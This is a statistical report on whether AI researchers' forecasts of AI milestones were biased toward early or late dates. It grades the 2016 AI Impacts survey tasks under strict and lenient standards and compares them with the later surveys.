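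The precision of the estimate of k depends on how many milestones have arrived. With 29 independent arrivals, the 95% interval for k runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. For the Putnam and laundry forecasts together, the formula gives a k of 1.5, but the interval runs from about 0.2 to 11 because only one of the two milestones has arrived.

The result also depends on how the analyst assumes the chance of arrival changes over time. If the chance rises each year, as it would with accelerating progress, few milestones arrive in the first years. An analyst who assumed a constant chance would then see fewer arrivals than expected and wrongly conclude that the forecast dates were too early. The dates that forecasters give for a 10% and a 90% chance of arrival help the analyst choose a better assumption.

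Exponential waits also pull the average log error slightly below zero. Even when every milestone has arrived, perfect median forecasts have an average log error of −0.21, because a few milestones arrive almost immediately. A t-test would need about 290 independent milestones to have an 80% chance of falsely indicating bias because of this, so the effect hardly matters for AI records of the usual size.

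### Early answers on prediction platforms

Prediction platforms often ask whether something will happen by a deadline. These questions can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but "no" only at the deadline. If 100 questions each have a ten-year deadline and a 50% chance of "yes", about 29 will have resolved after five years, all of them "yes", so the correct forecast of 50% will look far too low among the resolved questions.

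Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact odds. Whenever the forecasts were graded before the last deadline, events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. Lehmann also examined 2,018 resolved yes/no questions on Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still ahead, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 questions raised the frequency of "yes" for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

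The effect would be larger in a set of AI questions with more distant deadlines. It would make forecasters seem to have underestimated the speed of progress, even if some questions asked whether an old record would survive, because answers that come early always indicate fast progress.

Lehmann recommends dropping every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already resolved. A better solution, if forecasters are willing, is to collect a probability for each year, so that a grader can score the years that have passed. Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for this problem.

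Questions that ask for a date have the same fault. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, examined 41 such questions about AI. Seven had resolved, six of them before the Metaculus community's median date. The median date had passed for only seven of the 41, and four of those were still unresolved. Dillon's figures imply that, of the seven whose median date had passed, two resolved early and five were late or overdue. Choosing questions by median date rather than by whether they had resolved therefore reverses the apparent direction of the error, although neither split is statistically significant with seven questions.

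Unresolved questions can mislead in the other direction, because if nobody records an achievement, the forecast seems to have predicted it too early. Dillon noted that one of the overdue questions perhaps should have resolved already. The person who wrote many of the site's AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later.

### Which predictions enter the record

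Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, lists 20 whose dates have passed and marks all 20 incorrect. A sign test on these would be meaningless, despite a p-value of about two in a million, because the archive contains no closed prediction that came true and none from a sceptic who expected too little. It therefore cannot show how common either kind is. A collection of sceptics' failures would suggest the opposite bias just as strongly. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy noticed the same selection in arguments about long-range forecasting, where people who think it feasible list old forecasts that look prescient and people who doubt it list failures (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019).

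A collection of famous forecasts can be biased even if nobody selects them by outcome. Suppose 100 people forecast the same milestone, their median is exactly right, and their log errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. The ten who name the earliest dates will typically predict a wait less than a third as long as the true one. If journalists quote those ten because their dates are exciting, the public record will be biased toward early dates even though the group as a whole was not. Forecasts can also become famous because they came true. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, mention Isaac Asimov's 1964 forecasts for 2014, which the press celebrated for their accuracy without measuring it. They recommend grading several forecasters together so that one exceptional person does not determine the result.

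The choice of questions also distorts the record. A technology that nobody thought to forecast has no median date, so it isn't counted as an early arrival even though it surprised everyone. Leaving out these technologies makes forecasts look earlier, relative to events, than they were. Kott and Perconti consider the neglect of such cases a profound limitation of their own study and of the field.

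On the platforms, by contrast, a question gets asked only if somebody finds the event interesting enough. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that users of Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, overestimated the chance that events would happen. Since most AI questions ask about a new achievement, this general tendency would look like a belief in fast progress. Alexander suggests that Metaculus may also choose harder questions for AI than for other subjects, which could make AI forecasters look less accurate than they are.

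### Choosing forecasts without regard to outcomes

Reviewers can avoid selecting forecasts by outcome if they set a rule that doesn't depend on whether a forecast came true, then grade every forecast that meets it. Reviews of older technology forecasts show how to do this. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, used a complete list of 100 innovations from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kott and Perconti searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for forecasts of land warfare technology in 2020, and extracted 81 statements from five sources.

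Muehlhauser commissioned a larger review from the analytics company Bryce, reported in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Analysts extracted as many forecasts as they could from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, which Open Philanthropy had chosen for their rigour and relevance. The team had publicly registered its plan. The analysts could verify 435 of the 761 gradable forecasts.

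These rules kept the reviewers from improving or worsening the record by picking individual successes or failures, but they did not remove every kind of selection. *The Year 2000* was already famous when Albright graded it, and so was *Limits to Growth*, one of Mullins's documents. The 326 forecasts that Mullins's team did not verify may also have differed from the rest.

### Vague wording and the grader's discretion

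Even with a fixed sample, the number of forecasts counted as correct can depend on how graders interpret them. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much less open to interpretation.

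Mullins's analysts judged that 41% of the forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation. One forecast, made in 1964, was that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka fits that description but dates from 1942, so the analysts assumed that they had misunderstood the forecast. A literal grader could have recorded that the weapon arrived 42 years early.

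Graders can also replace a claim with one that is easier to check. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. *Boys Who Cried AI* marks this prediction as incorrect because the number of American radiologists has grown and AI has not replaced them, but neither fact settles whether AI reads scans better. Graders also vary widely in strictness. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu judged only 7% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions accurate, while Kurzweil has claimed that most came true.

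The cut-off for success can matter as much as how the forecast is read. Kott and Perconti let their graders give partial credit, from 0 for a false statement to 1 for a true one, and the average score was 0.76. The success rate is 81% if a score of 0.5 counts as correct, but 73% if the score has to be higher than 0.5. They also report a rate of 89%, which counts every forecast that pointed to a promising direction for research as a success.

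Using several graders shows which forecasts are too vague to grade. Albright had eight experts independently rate each of the 100 innovations on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that they agreed most on plain statements, such as satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and least on ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Averaging grades, like averaging forecasts, does not remove a shared bias. This is a concern for Kott and Perconti's review because all ten graders were senior civilian scientists in the US Army.

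Blind graders decide when a milestone happened without seeing the forecast date or knowing who gave it, so they cannot settle doubtful cases in favour of a preferred conclusion. For AI milestones, one person could write exact criteria and several others could date the first system to meet them, before anyone compares those dates with the forecasts. Strict criteria might still make every milestone's date late, so it helps to repeat the count with looser ones.

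### Which way older technology forecasts erred

Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by 2000, and Albright's panel judged about 45 of them to be accurate forecasts. Muehlhauser thinks that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 to come true, and even on the mildest reading he considers, they should have expected nearly 60. Overall, then, the forecasts put innovations too early. The list could hardly have shown the opposite error, because an innovation counts as a success whether it arrived in 1970 or 1999. And since every item was a prediction that something would happen, general overconfidence would produce the same shortfall as a specific belief in fast progress. Forecasts about computers and communication did much better, at about 80% correct.

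Kott and Perconti's review has a similar limitation. Nearly all of its statements are predictions that a technology will exist by 2020, so almost every error means that a technology came too late or not at all. The graders also finished by 2018, when some technologies still had two years to appear. The forecasters' hedges might have shown whether they expected more than 76% of the statements to come true, but Kott and Perconti removed phrases such as "it is possible" to make the statements gradable. The study therefore doesn't clearly show whether the forecasts were biased in one direction. As in Albright's review, forecasts about information technology did better, averaging 0.87 compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

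A review can find errors in both directions only if it has the dates when the predicted events happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, reported that forecasters overestimated the time to an event as often as they underestimated it. The project began with 310 verified forecasts, and a later extension verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, used the same approach in 2018 and again found errors equally likely in either direction.

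The 2018 figures show why this is weak evidence against bias. Mullins calculated timing errors only for the 236 of the 423 forecasts whose events had happened, leaving out the other 187. When the averages for each forecasting method are combined, these events came about one year earlier than forecast. Among the forecasts obtained by consulting experts, 19 events had happened, on average six years earlier than forecast, but another 39 had not happened.

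Mullins also excluded 12 outliers with reported signed errors above 23 years, meaning that the events came very late. Including them would change the average from one year early to slightly late. The 187 missing events would probably move the balance further towards lateness, but not all of them should count as late. Many of the forecasts concerned population or the economy, where a missed figure may have nothing to do with the speed of progress. Fye and colleagues' even split may have the same weakness.

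Muehlhauser (2019) drew no conclusion from these reviews about whether the errors lean in one direction. The old forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few had a clear incentive to be accurate. Baselines showing how easy the forecasts had been were also rare, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess baselines in the studies by Fye and Mullins. The 2016 survey of AI researchers is easier to test because AI Impacts chose the tasks in advance and asked for explicit dates and probabilities.

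## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, graded ten years on

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. Each respondent considered four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so some medians are based on few answers, and only 24 people considered StarCraft. A task counted as feasible if a top lab could achieve it within a year. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that a task was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

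Among respondents who answered in years, the median for a 50% chance was exactly 10 years for 15 of the 32 tasks, which suggests that many chose a round number. The median was shorter for 13 tasks, at 3 to 8.5 years, and longer for four, at 20 to 50 years. By December 2026, the median dates for 28 tasks have passed.

These are plain medians, and other ways of combining the answers give different dates. Grace and colleagues also averaged everyone's probability distributions, including those of people who had answered in probabilities. The plain median for AI to beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as those players have is 8.5 years, and the combined figure is 17.6. The milestone is therefore either two years overdue or not due until 2034. *Forecasting AI Progress* used a third method, which moved the date for winning at poker from mid-2019 to mid-2021. Pluribus, a program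 by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals in a result published in July 2019, so the poker forecast was either right or two years too late.

### Two gradings from 2023

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities graded the survey in February 2023, six and a half years after it closed. Levermore (2023) assumed that anything achieved in public by then had been feasible a year earlier, and so tested the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. The forecasts implied about nine successes by that point, and Levermore counted ten, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because many of the grades were debatable.

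Ten successes are no evidence of bias by the test for yes/no questions (z = 0.3). Fifteen would have been significant evidence that the forecasts were too slow (z = 2.6), and seven would have been weak evidence that they were too fast (z = −1.1). Doubt about the grades therefore mattered more than the difference between nine and ten successes.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. By this measure, the researchers predicted how many tasks AI would manage but showed little skill at predicting which ones. Levermore's method may understate their skill, because it rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, although this was a single shuffle.

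Levermore also tested for bias by multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by the same factor. Multiplying should have improved the score if the forecasts were too early, and dividing should have improved it if they were too late. Neither did. Multiplying by 1.2 and 1.5 gave scores of 0.25 and 0.27, and dividing gave 0.24 and 0.29.

The rounding makes this a crude test. The median for StarCraft was five years, and multiplying it by 1.2 gives six. Because six years is past the cut-off of five and a half, the probability used for scoring fell from 50% to 10% in one step. A more gradual calculation might have favoured a small shift.

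The scores also depend on how individual tasks are graded. Another version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023), gave the original forecasts 0.19 and the shifted ones 0.21 to 0.27. The scores differ because Levermore changed the grades for two tasks, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in games. The number of tasks judged achieved stayed at ten.

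The researchers gave eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by the cut-off, and AI had managed four of them. The other four were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. AI had also managed six of the 24 tasks they gave lower chances, and all six involved language, code or images.

Alexander's grades from June 2023 differ from Levermore's on only one task, the high-school history essay, which Alexander counted as achieved in 2023, exactly on time. Their agreement on the other tasks is weaker evidence than two independent gradings would be, because Levermore's grades were already public.

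Alexander counted six tasks as early and six as late, but a strict recount of the dates in his table gives eight late. AI still could not do five of these after their median dates had passed: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, fast learning of Atari games, and laundry. It did the other three, but after their median dates: grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists, and answering simple factual questions. A sign test on six early against eight late gives p = 0.79, so the recount is no more evidence of bias than the even split.

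However, the six early tasks were not due until 2026, and another nine due that year were still pending. Among the tasks already due, eight were late and none early (p = 0.008), which suggests that the forecasts put them too soon. *Forecasting AI Progress* had earlier counted two successes by January 2022, compared with the 3.9 implied by the 2016 answers, but this shortfall was not statistically significant.

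### Evidence since 2023

Newer evidence cannot reverse most of the late grades from 2023. It matters most for the tasks that were not yet due.

Robots reached one of these, the 5 km race, almost exactly on time. The task was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners through city streets. Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has in a half marathon* (2026) reports that a robot from the phone maker Honor finished a half marathon near Beijing in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, without remote control. The human record is about 57 minutes. At the robot's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run it. In 2025, the forecast date would have looked much too early, because that year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that in August 2026 robots also beat the men's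 world records for 100, 400 and 1,500 metres, though under their own rules.

Other robot tasks remain undone. Laundry is still difficult for robots, as the towel-folding robot showed, and there is no accepted demonstration of a general-purpose robot that can build whatever Lego set it is given.

The evidence on games is harder to interpret. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts that task as achieved, but Levermore and Alexander do not. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of StarCraft players on the European server but did not beat the very best. As of 2022, no large lab had put effort into Angry Birds, so the lack of a success there does not prove that the task was infeasible. Another task was to play a random computer game as well as a human novice after ten minutes of practice. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026)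 reports that Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June 2026, but took about 50 hours.

In mathematics, AI was decades ahead of the forecasts. Other systems besides AxiomProver did well on the December 2025 Putnam. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a theorem prover that solved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, proved ten. It also mentions Numina-Lean-Agent, which paired Claude with proof-checking tools and solved all 12. On the previous year's exam, the model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90.

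The other mathematical task, with a median date of 2066, was to prove theorems publishable in top journals. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in about two months of 2026, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. A strict grader could still withhold credit, because the survey required AI to produce such theorems routinely and to choose what to prove. It did not require papers, which some readers doubted the agents could write unaided.

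### All 32 tasks under two standards

The grades below are this report's own. Under the strict grading, a task counts as achieved only if a public result fits the task's wording, and the date achieved is the date of that result. This is sometimes harsh. Translation, for example, counts as not achieved, though few people would now say that AI translates worse than an untrained bilingual.

The lenient grading uses the survey's definition of feasible and dates each task a year before its first demonstration. It counts Agent57 and the recent theorems as successes. It also counts as done seven tasks that current AI can plausibly do but that have no agreed date: two kinds of translation, recognising an object from one image, reading aloud, two kinds of song, and working out the laws of a virtual world. These seven grades are assumptions meant to show how far a generous grader could move the result.

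An asterisk marks a disputed grade. Median dates are in the middle of the year unless the table gives another time.

| Task | Median date | First demonstration | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language, sound, images, code and science** | | | | |
| Group unfamiliar images* | End of 2020 | 2021 | Late | Early |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | November 2022 | Late | Late |
| Learn to sort long lists* | 2021 | November 2022 | Late | Late |
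| Phone banking | 2022 | None agreed | Late | Late |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual* | 2023 | None agreed | Late | Early |
| High-school history essay* | 2023 | 2023 | On time | Early |
| Recognise an object from one image* | 2024 | None agreed | Late | Early |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 | Early | Early |
| Write simple Python code* | 2026 | 2021 | Early | Early |
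| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2022 | Early | Early |
| Answer open-ended questions | 2026 | November 2022 | Early | Early |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | November 2022 | Early | Early |
| Explain moves in games* | 2026 | November 2022 | Early | Early |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films* | 2026 | None agreed | Late | Early |
| Read aloud like a voice actor* | 2026 | None agreed | Late | Early |
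| Compose a US Top 40 song* | 2026 | None agreed | Late | Early |
| Imitate a particular artist's songs* | 2026 | None agreed | Late | Early |
| Work out the laws of a virtual world* | 2026 | None agreed | Late | Early |
| Decode a newly discovered language | 2036 | None agreed | Not due | Not due |
| Write a best-selling novel | 2046 | None agreed | Not due | Not due |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | December 2025 | Early | Early |
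| Prove publishable theorems* | 2066 | August 2026, disputed | Not due | Early |
| **Games and robots** | | | | |
| Win the World Series of Poker* | 2019 | July 2019 | On time | Early |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2020 | None agreed | Late | Late |
| Beat the best at StarCraft | 2021 | None agreed | Late | Late |
| Learn half of Atari games in 20 minutes | 2021 | None agreed | Late | Late |
| Fold laundry | End of 2021 | None agreed | Late | Late |
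| Beat the best at Go with human-sized practice | End of 2024 | None agreed | Late | Late |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games* | 2026 | March 2020, disputed | Late | Early |
| Play a random game after ten minutes | 2026 | None agreed | Late | Undecided |
| Win a 5 km race | 2026 | April 2026 | Early | Early |
| Build any Lego set | 2026 | None agreed | Late | Undecided |

The Python and sorting tasks are disputed because of their wording. The Python task, for example, was to write a sorting program from only a specification and some examples, but AI models are trained on many such programs.

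Two tasks are undecided under the lenient grading because a demonstration by mid-2027 would imply that they were feasible by mid-2026. For example, if someone demonstrates a robot next spring that can build any Lego set, the Lego forecast would count as right or too slow, although it looks overdue today.

### The direction depends on the grader

Of the 28 tasks whose median forecast dates have passed, the strict grading counts seven as early, two as on time and 19 as late. The sign test gives p = 0.03, which suggests that the forecasts were too fast. The lenient grading counts 18 as early, eight as late and two as undecided, which gives p = 0.08 in the opposite direction, with the forecasts too slow. The two gradings agree on the direction for 15 tasks, of which seven were early and eight late.

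Even these p-values overstate the evidence, because the tasks are not independent. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT met five of the milestones when it was released in November 2022. Three counted as early and two as late only because their median forecast dates differed. If the errors had a correlation of just 0.1, 26 tasks would carry about as much information as seven independent ones.

The average log error is +0.09 under the strict grading and −0.11 under the lenient one, so the best single correction would lengthen the forecasts by 9% or shorten them by 10%, respectively. Typical misses were much larger, at a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7. Under both gradings, the squared bias is only about 4% of the mean squared error, and a t-test gives p of about 0.3.

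These averages are rough. For tasks still not achieved, they include only the wait so far, which understates how late those tasks will be. The seven tasks given the benefit of the doubt count as arriving exactly on the median date, which may understate how early they were.

The survival formula handles unachieved tasks better and can include all 32. Under the strict grading, it gives a correction factor of 1.8, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.5, so the forecasts look too fast. Under the lenient grading, the factor is 0.9, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.5. The strict grading counts 19 tasks, including ordinary translation, as still beyond AI, so its factor is best read as an upper limit. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the tasks as independent.

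### The ten-year probabilities

The respondents who answered in probabilities provide a separate test, which was impossible in 2023. AI Impacts published their median probabilities of success within ten years for the 32 tasks, which add up to 12.9 expected successes. The strict grading counts 13 successes by mid-2026, almost exactly as forecast. The lenient grading counts 22, which would make the forecasts much too slow (z = 3.6), though z would fall to about 1.8 with a correlation of 0.1 between tasks.

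The strict count is close to the lowest a reasonable grader could defend, so these probabilities were probably either right in total or too low. But the answers given in years look too early under the same grading, so part of the survey's apparent bias comes from how the question was worded.

Under the strict grading, respondents got the total number of successes right but predicted poorly which tasks would succeed. They gave a 90% chance to Angry Birds, 55% to laundry, 25% to the history essay and 5% to the Putnam. Their Brier score is 0.26 under the strict grading, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, and 0.34 under the lenient grading. Raising or lowering every forecast by the same amount could not have fixed the strict result, because the average probability was already right.

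Respondents who answered in years were also overconfident about the tasks that looked easiest. For nine tasks, the date by which they gave AI a 90% chance of success was mid-2026 or earlier, so AI should have managed about eight. It clearly managed four: grouping images, sorting lists, answering factual questions and playing poker. Phone banking is arguable, and the other four have no accepted demonstration. If the 90% dates had been right and the tasks independent, the chance of five or fewer successes would have been below 1%.

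### Games and robots came later than language and mathematics

Levermore noticed in 2023 that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The difference persists under both gradings. Among tasks now due, the average log error for games and robots is +0.35 under the strict grading and +0.13 under the lenient one. For all other tasks, the averages are −0.06 and −0.21. Games and robots took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the rest, relative to the forecasts. This comparison is more reliable than the overall direction of error, because a stricter or more generous standard tends to shift both groups' averages the same way.

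These averages exclude the mathematical tasks because their median dates are decades away, but including them would widen the gap. Levermore described the pattern before AI reached the Putnam milestone, so that result supports the pattern better than the cases that suggested it. The 5 km race is a counterexample, because robots went from far behind to faster than any human within a year.

Lack of effort may explain part of the delay in games, since winning at Angry Birds has little commercial value compared with writing and coding. If labs could have beaten the game years ago, the grade understates the forecast's accuracy.

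Another possible explanation is that researchers made short forecasts too short and long ones too long, rather than misjudging particular subjects. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because six of the 13 tasks with median forecasts under ten years were games or laundry, compared with four of the 15 at ten years, and both mathematical tasks had very long medians. The ten-year tasks do not yet help, because even those that AI still cannot do are only about six months overdue.

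## The surveys of 2022 to 2024 and the moving horizon

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, which lets researchers compare forecasts of the same task made at different times before AI could do it.

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 (17%) replied. The list again contained all 32 tasks, some of which AI had already managed. Only about 6% of the respondents had taken part in 2016, so differences between the two surveys mostly reflect different respondents rather than individuals changing their minds.

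### Nine early and none late

In June 2023, ten months after the 2022 survey closed, Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had managed before their median dates and none that were late. No task could have been late yet, because the earliest median date, for Angry Birds, was 2024. A sign test on these counts gives p = 0.004, but for this reason it is not strong evidence that the forecasts were too slow.

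The count of nine is also disputable. Alexander's article grades the tasks twice, once against the 2016 forecasts and once against the 2022 forecasts. The first table lists filming a scene from a new angle as achieved in 2021 and transcribing speech as achieved in 2022, but the second lists both as not achieved. Counting them would make the split eleven to nothing, which is no more informative.

The dates that respondents gave for a 10% chance allow a fairer test, because AI can achieve a task before its 10% date at any time. If the forecasts were right, each task had at most a 10% chance of being achieved that early, so at most about three of the 32 should have been by June 2023. According to Alexander, eight were. If the tasks were independent, chance would produce eight or more only about 1.2% of the time.

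That figure overstates the evidence in two ways. First, AI could already do three of the nine tasks before the survey began: win at poker, group unfamiliar images and write simple Python code. Without them, AI achieved five or six of the remaining 29 tasks before their 10% dates (p = 0.16 or 0.06), depending on which of the nine was the exception. Second, five of the nine arrived together with ChatGPT in November 2022. A correlation of just 0.1 between tasks would lower the z-score for the full count of eight from 2.8 to 1.4, which is not significant.

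Winning at poker was one of the three tasks AI had achieved before the survey. Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but in 2022 the median respondent thought AI was still five years from winning. Alexander considered whether respondents saw a question about something already done and assumed they were misreading it. The five tasks that ChatGPT achieved provide a check on that explanation, because nobody had publicly achieved them when the survey closed. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could manage it within a year. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, so its five tasks were already feasible by that definition, but the median answers for them ranged from about four to ten years.

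Many respondents, then, seem not to have known what the best systems of 2022 could do. This made their forecasts too slow for those tasks, but someone who misjudges current systems could still have a good sense of how fast AI improves. Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2.

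### The 2022 dates that have since passed

Five of the 2022 median dates have now passed, and a sixth falls at the end of December 2026. The strict and lenient gradings of the 2016 survey give the same result for each of the six when applied to the new dates.

| Task | 2022 median date | First demonstration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2024 | None agreed | Late |
| Beat the best at StarCraft | 2025 | None agreed | Late |
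| Group unfamiliar images | 2025 | 2021 | Early, but before the survey |
| Write simple Python code | 2025 | 2021 | Early, but before the survey |
| High-school history essay | 2025 | 2023 | Early |
| Answer simple factual questions | End of 2026 | November 2022 | Early |

Four of the six tasks were early and two were late (p = 0.69). Excluding the two that AI had managed before the survey leaves two early and two late. Choosing the tasks by median date removes the apparent bias, although six tasks could have revealed only a very large one.

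A much larger group comes due in mid-2027, because 16 of the 32 medians were exactly five years. Under the strict grading, AI has already done six of those 16 tasks. If it did no more of them by then, the count for all tasks due would be ten early and 12 late. The lenient grading accepts another six, including translation and reading aloud, so the count would be 16 early and at most six late. The direction of the error therefore depends on the grader, as it did with the 2016 survey.

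The survival formula can use the tasks that are not yet due. If we exclude the four tasks that AI had managed before the survey, the strict grading gives a correction factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 3, so it does not show whether the 2022 forecasts were too short or too long. The forecasts look much worse under the lenient grading, which counts at least 11 tasks as already feasible when respondents said they were years away.

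### Naming the same distance every time

The writer Charles Platt observed that people tend to predict transformative AI about 30 years away, whenever they make the forecast. Alexander calls this Platt's Law and suspects that something similar happened with the shorter forecasts. A researcher may answer "six years" because it sounds right for a problem that is hard but not hopeless, and that answer would sound equally right in 2016 and in 2022.

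The forecast dates moved later by a median of three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. That is halfway between the zero years expected if respondents had kept to fixed dates and the six expected if they had always predicted the same wait. In Alexander's table, 27 of the 32 dates moved later. For five tasks, including the 5 km race, the median wait was the same in 2022 as in 2016, and for poker and Go it was longer. The average movement was only about one year, because the dates for publishable theorems, the Putnam and a best-selling novel moved earlier by 14 to 29 years.

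A hypothetical example shows how this habit affects a measurement of bias. A panel answers "eight years" whenever a task sounds hard but possible. AI then achieves four such tasks, one in 2023, two in 2024 and one in 2025.

| Year asked | Date named | Actual waits (years) | Average log error | Best correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2018 | 13, 14, 14, 15 | +0.56 | 1.75 |
| 2016 | 2024 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
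| 2022 | 2030 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | −1.46 | 0.23 |

The panel knows equally little about the tasks each time, yet its forecast dates are too early in 2010, almost perfect in 2016 and far too late in 2022. The direction of error depends on how far away the tasks happen to be. Applying the 2010 correction factor to the 2022 forecast would make it worse by moving it from 2030 to 2036.

The real surveys show some of this pattern. Under the strict grading, AI has clearly achieved eight tasks since the 2022 survey: the five from ChatGPT, the history essay, the Putnam and the 5 km race. For seven of them, the 2016 date was closer than the 2022 date, although the later respondents had six more years of evidence. Respondents in 2016 gave 2026 for the race, the year a robot reached the required speed, but those in 2022 gave 2032. The exception is the Putnam, whose date moved from 2051 to 2027 and which AI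 achieved in December 2025. This comparison favours the 2016 survey, however, because earlier dates were likely to be closer for tasks that AI has already achieved. For laundry and StarCraft, the later dates were less wrong.

Moving a forecast date back can be correct. If AI has the same chance each year of learning to do a task, the median remaining wait stays the same for as long as AI can't do it. A researcher who saw no real progress on laundry between 2016 and 2022 was right to forecast about five years again. Moving the date back causes errors when the forecaster misses progress that has brought the task closer.

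The forecasts of human-level AI moved differently. In 2016 the combined forecast put it 45 years away. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported 37 years, so the forecast date stayed at about 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* matched the answers of 49 people between 2016 and 2019, and their combined date moved 14 years later in those three years. If their combined answer had been the same number of years away both times, the date would have moved only three years later.

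### After ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. It widened the invitation from two publication venues to six and offered $50 for taking part. 2,778 people replied, 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares their answers with those from 2022. The date for an even chance of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Respondents from the two original venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider invitation doesn't explain the change.

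The forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. The predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because more than a year had passed between the surveys, the average predicted wait shrank by a little over two years.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 evidently thought the 2022 dates were too late, but only outcomes can show whether they were, and the 2023 dates could be further from the truth. The task dates had also moved mostly later between 2016 and 2022, before moving mostly earlier in 2023. If researchers were steadily learning that AI comes sooner than they expect, they would keep moving their dates earlier. These revisions look more like reactions to recent news.

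The sample probably biases the results slightly towards late dates. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than the others, but were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond. AI Impacts infers in its methods *FAQ* that a fully representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date. This effect must be small compared with the effect of question wording.

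### How the wording moves the dates

The surveys include two questions about human-level AI. One is when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other is when they could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
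| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the answers to the two questions has never been less than 69 years. (Grace and colleagues now give 2136 for the second 2016 figure, which makes little difference here.) Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, also suggest that people may have pictured physical work, or the actual adoption of AI, when they read the word "occupation".

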